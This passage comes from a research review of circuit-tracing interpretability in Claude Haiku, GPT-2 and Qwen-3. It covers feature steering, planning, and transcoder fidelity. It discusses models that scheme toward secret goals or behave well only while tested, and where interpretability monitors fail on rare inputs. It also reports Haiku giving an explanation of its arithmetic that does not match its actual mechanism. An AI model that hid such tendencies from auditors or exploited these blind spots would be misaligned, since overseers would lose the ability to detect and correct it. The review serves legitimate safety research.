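They then injected features for "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. It often rewrote the whole line to lead up to that word. For example, its continuation of a poem about moonlight changed from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green." One injection of "rabbit" produced a line ending in "hare", so that feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

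The 70% figure measures what Haiku writes, so it doesn't depend on the graph. But it shows only that these features can control an ending, not that Haiku normally uses them to plan. Suppressing features that are already active is better evidence of normal use, but the detailed suppression results cover only one couplet.

### Features that work outside the original prompt

Researchers can also check whether a feature does the same job in text unlike the prompt where they found it. Haiku's lookup-table feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 passed this test. It fired in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. It also fired in academic citations. To predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which came out in 1995, Haiku apparently adds 36 to 1959, the year before the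 journal was founded.

When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected from the table. Suppressing the original feature had little direct effect on the output, but it changed the answer indirectly, through later features. Because this effect takes several steps, the experiment is a meaningful test of the graph.

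The researchers also asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They replaced the antonym features with synonym features taken from an English prompt, and Haiku gave a synonym in the right language all three times. Of the 27 features in the multilingual part of the circuit, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Comparing pruned graphs would therefore have made the shared mechanism look much smaller than it is.

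These swaps needed unnaturally strong activations. The researchers set the synonym features to six times their activation on the synonym prompt, though about four times was generally enough to change the answer. In the Dallas example, replacing Texas with a place that isn't a US state also took a stronger injection than replacing it with another state. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such places fit less naturally into the circuit. The features might also capture only part of what Haiku uses to represent the concept, in which case the need for strong injections would be a sign of low fidelity.

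### Greater-than in GPT-2

Researchers have no known mechanism against which to check a CLT's account of how Haiku writes poems. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (2025) tests a CLT on a task whose mechanism was already partly known. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien identified neurons in GPT-2 small that help it complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The neurons suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

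Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features, built an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt, and selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten likeliest endings. For each feature $f$ and possible ending $t$, it computed

$$\text{attribution}(f,t) = \left(\sum_{\ell} a_f\,\mathbf{w}_{dec}^{f \to \ell}\right) \cdot \mathbf{u}_t,$$

where $a_f$ is the feature's activation, $\mathbf{w}_{dec}^{f \to \ell}$ is its decoder vector for layer $\ell$, and $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the vector GPT-2 uses to score the token $t$. Repeating this for about 100 starting years gives a grid for each feature. If a feature compares the two years, the boundary between suppressed and promoted endings should move as the starting year changes.

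For some of the most influential features, the boundary hardly changed with the starting year. The feature with the strongest edge to the ending "18" mainly promoted endings above 60 regardless, so it would favour 1762 even for a war that began in 1790. Another feature ranked 14th of 137 even though it promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

Together, these features could still compare years correctly. A feature that always favours late years, combined with many that each handle a few starting years, would give a sensible answer most of the time. But this is closer to a lookup table than to the general rule the neurons seemed to follow. Goodfire suggests that choosing features from many prompts instead of one might remove the distracting ones.

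The comparison with known neurons is independent of the graph, but it can't establish which description is right. The CLT found relevant features without the laborious experiments of the earlier study, but Goodfire reports no ablation or steering to confirm them. The grids also conflict with the features' strongest activations in ordinary text, where the leading feature seems to respond to the larger of several years. This may be because the grid measures each feature in isolation and omits effects that pass through other features.

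### Planning in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen used PLTs to look for planning in the Qwen-3 models, with stricter criteria and more controls. They say a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a future word that causes it both to write that word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits the word (backward planning). Predicting a model's later output from its activations isn't enough to show planning, because a model counting 0, 2, 4, 6 produces predictable output without needing to plan.

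Their simplest task was to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", but only because "accountant" comes after it. The researchers measured performance before building any graphs. Only Qwen-3 14B and larger models produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models always produced "a".

They then used a fixed rule to identify planning features. A feature qualified if it was active at the end of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of its ten most activating texts. Setting these features to zero made the models worse at examples they had got right. Multiplying the features by five on examples the models had got wrong made "an" much more likely. Boosting random features from the same position didn't help, so the improvement didn't come merely from disturbing the model.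 Nearly all of these effects were on "an" examples. A model can usually get "a" examples right by defaulting to "a", which is far more common.

As another control, the researchers tested whether "accountant" features simply promote "an" directly. They repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, which blocks indirect effects, and the results were much weaker. The planning features therefore act partly through later features that choose the article, as the graph showed.

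For couplets, the researchers steered the largest models towards a different rhyme by suppressing the original rhyme's features at the end of the first line and adding features for the new one. The models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, whereas they rhymed successfully about 60% of the time without steering. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the steered and original second lines, then steered the models towards the new rhyme again. The models were equally likely to produce it after either line, so the earlier words of the steered line had not been chosen to lead up to the new rhyme. The researchers therefore found little backward planning, unlike in Haiku.

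That could be a real difference between the models. Haiku may be more capable, and a few features in the larger Qwen models seemed to plan short phrases such as "in the night". But the transcoders could also explain part of the difference. Qwen-3's rhyme features often represent only a vowel or a final consonant, and the rule for finding these features missed a fair number of them. Steering with an incomplete set of features could change the rhyme without reproducing the model's full plan.

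Low fidelity therefore weakens negative findings more than positive ones. If changing a feature reliably changes what the model writes, the result is informative even when most of the graph is error. But if researchers find no planning features, they can't conclude that the model doesn't plan unless they know that the transcoder would have captured such features. Hanna and Ameisen observed little complex planning in Qwen-3. They connect their work to scheming, in which a model works towards secret goals, and the negative finding is the important one for that purpose.

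### A practical test against other tools

Mao and colleagues also used differences between their circuits to identify which stage of a chat assistant's memory (Write, Manage or Read) caused a wrong answer, with an accuracy of 76.2%. A language model given a record of each stage achieved 73.1%, and a classifier trained on the model's hidden states achieved 67.4%.

The circuit method scored highest, but only 3.1 points above a language model that needed no transcoders. The method also transferred to other benchmarks without retraining. The researchers read the circuits instead of steering them because amplifying the circuits for content was fragile.

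They also checked the circuits on examples not used in the search. For each stage, they set the ten most important features to zero and measured the change in the probability of the model's chosen token. They compared this with the change from removing random features in the same layers. The table gives the difference between the two changes, so 0 means the circuit features mattered no more than random ones.

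| Qwen3 model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| 4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| 8B | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| 14B | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |

All three effects are largest in the 4B model. Mao and colleagues think bigger models spread the computation over more features, which would explain why removing 100 features instead of ten raised the Write effect from 0.224 to 0.358 in the 8B model but hardly changed it in the 4B model. The pattern could also arise because the larger models' transcoders are worse, since every model has the same number of features per layer and larger models presumably need more. Under either explanation, researchers learn less from a list of ten features when the model is larger.

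### Prompts that error nodes block

Some investigations fail before researchers can form a hypothesis. Error nodes hid what had led Haiku to refuse the scrambled malware request, and the problem isn't limited to strange prompts. In their joint account of work at several organisations, Lindsey and colleagues say that in many cases error nodes are "simply too prevalent" for researchers to trace the important circuits, though they don't give a proportion. Much of this work was on small open models, which should be the easiest to replace faithfully.

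The same groups also had successes. In Llama 3.2 1B, they describe features that track where a clause ends and influence how the model reads "Because the suspect changed the file", which could continue with "he was arrested" or "was discarded". Changing these features changed the model's continuation.

Graphs also leave out features that are switched off. In Haiku, features for familiar people switch off "can't answer" features, so the graph for a question about Michael Jordan omits them. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing that prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This worked because they knew which comparison to make. Someone searching for an unknown mechanism would have tens of millions of inactive features to consider.

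### Why fidelity is worst on unusual inputs

A transcoder learns to minimise its average error on the training text. If unusual inputs make up a fraction $p$ of that text, the average error is

$$\bar{\epsilon} = (1-p)\,\epsilon_{\text{ordinary}} + p\,\epsilon_{\text{unusual}}.$$

Suppose that one token in a million comes from an unusual kind of prompt, and that the transcoder's error on those tokens is 100% instead of 20%. The average error rises by 0.00008 percentage points. Correcting this would reduce the training loss by almost nothing, and no published error figure would reveal the problem. A feature for a rare concept also takes up space in the dictionary that a feature for a more common concept could use.

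Many of the inputs that matter for safety are unusual. People who try to get around a model's safeguards look for strange wording, because developers have already trained the model to handle ordinary requests. A model might also behave badly only in circumstances that rarely occur in text. A transcoder can therefore improve steadily on average while staying poor on the inputs that would most concern an auditor.

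Error nodes at least let an auditor see that the graph for the malware prompt is mostly error and treat it as a failed test. A developer can also add known attacks to the transcoder's training data, but new kinds of attack would still be unlike that data. Error nodes also don't show when a transcoder reconstructs an activation by the wrong mechanism.

### Graphs as a source of hypotheses

The case for working with imperfect graphs is strongest when researchers want ideas to test. If each graph has an independent one-in-four chance of being readable, as Haiku's rough success rate suggests, a researcher who tries ten prompts that all show the same behaviour has a 94% chance of getting at least one readable graph. An auditor who must explain all ten has about a one-in-a-million chance of success. Real prompts aren't independent, so the true gap is probably smaller.

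In their joint account, Lindsey and colleagues distinguish methods that test a specific hypothesis from methods that suggest one. They argue that mechanisms in language models are often surprising, so researchers need ways to examine the data without deciding in advance what to look for. The rhyme study supports this argument, since its result surprised the researchers, who had expected the model to improvise. Lindsey and colleagues also think existing tools, though imperfect, can answer many important questions, and they want the field to spend more of its effort using them. If they are right, circuit tracing can be worthwhile even without further improvement in fidelity.

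The obvious objection is that there may be cheaper ways to get hypotheses. The joint account itself, in a section by Nanda and Lindsey, lists several:

- observing how a model responds to a well-chosen mix of prompts
- analysing its written reasoning at scale
- training many linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept in a model's activations
- tracing an output back to the training examples responsible for it
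- asking a language model to guess the mechanism

The account also credits purely behavioural experiments with discovering several important phenomena, including written reasoning that doesn't reflect how a model reached its answer.

An addition example shows why some of these alternatives may fall short. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1. Its features showed two parallel routes, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out the last digit. Anyone who relied on Haiku's explanation would have formed the wrong hypothesis.

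Probes avoid that problem, but a researcher has to choose the concept first. Hanna and Ameisen accept that probes could replace transcoders in their planning tests, though researchers would have to train new probes for each task and would lose detail. Ameisen and colleagues describe training a CLT as a large initial effort that is spread over later investigations. A CLT is therefore easier to justify for a model that many people will study for years than for one that its developer will soon replace.

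Nobody has settled which approach finds correct explanations faster. Nanda and Lindsey propose measuring the time from noticing a new behaviour to confirming an explanation. They also suggest a benchmark in which researchers look for secrets that others have planted in a model. Either would measure the value of circuit tracing better than another comparison of replacement scores.

### Whether interpretability can provide assurance

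In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei sets a much more ambitious goal: something like an MRI scan for AI, with a high probability of detecting tendencies to deceive or seek power, along with many other problems. He argues that behavioural tests can't do this alone, because a deceptive model could behave well during testing. He expects such scans to become a key part of how developers test their most capable models.

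Amodei says he would bet strongly on reaching this point within five to ten years. He also says Anthropic's nearer goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Neither forecast is specific to CLTs, so other methods could fulfil them. As early evidence, he describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some with help from interpretability tools.

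By his own estimate, even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the largest Haiku CLT, with 30 million features, could represent at most 3% of them, even if every feature stood for a different concept. The CLT would cover a larger share of the computation, since dictionaries tend to learn common concepts first. It would still miss the rare ones, and an auditor can't assume they are harmless.

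*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* disputes that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. It is a personal reply by a writer who used to hold the view it criticises, and who later acknowledged that Amodei had not explicitly claimed interpretability was the only reliable path. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how reliable interpretability can become. The evidence from circuit tracing supports the writer's doubt, because certifying that a model has no dangerous mechanism requires a negative finding, and missing features undermine negative findings most.

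Amodei's best answer is that even partial success is useful, because he would use scans alongside other methods and every advance makes problems easier to find. How much an imperfect scan adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the other tests. If behavioural tests and scans each miss 20% of dangerous models, together they miss 4% when their failures are independent, but still 20% when they fail on the same models. Both could miss a model that misbehaves only on rare inputs, since testers may never try those inputs and the transcoder would represent them poorly if they did.

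A "radically different" decomposition, which Ameisen and colleagues say is possible, could also replace CLTs. Much of the work would still be useful, since they say researchers can use the same attribution graphs, pruning, interface and interventions with PLTs or neurons instead of a CLT. This is a good argument for continuing to develop circuit tracing, but a weaker one for training ever larger CLTs, which researchers might discard.

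### Keeping up with new models

The Haiku case studies appeared in March 2025, five months after the model's release. Lindsey and colleagues already call Haiku a "then-frontier" model in their later joint account, and Hanna and Ameisen used the newer Claude 4 Sonnet to grade some of their Qwen-3 results.

Researchers outside the large companies are further behind. Hanna and Ameisen say that circuit studies of open models with more than 8 billion parameters are still rare, and that the lack of open transcoders for large models limits this research. For this reason, they studied circuits only in models of up to 14 billion parameters, although they tested the behaviour of a 32-billion-parameter model. Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters also struggled with complex planning tasks, so they could not study the kinds of planning that raise the most concern.

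Amodei describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and his dates put interpretability behind. In 2025 he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If the scan takes five to ten years from the essay, it would arrive between 2030 and 2035, which could be three to nine years after the systems that most need it. He argues that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use some of it for interpretability. That wouldn't close the gap unless interpretability also sped up or AI progressed more slowly than his earliest date implies.

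The gap would matter less if findings carried over between models. Hanna and Ameisen point out that the circuits for two-step questions look similar in Gemma-2 (2B) and in the much more capable Claude models, so studying a small model can suggest what to look for in a large one. But their couplet results differ from Haiku's, so researchers need to test each finding again on the new model, either with a transcoder trained for that model or with a tool that needs less compute, such as a probe.
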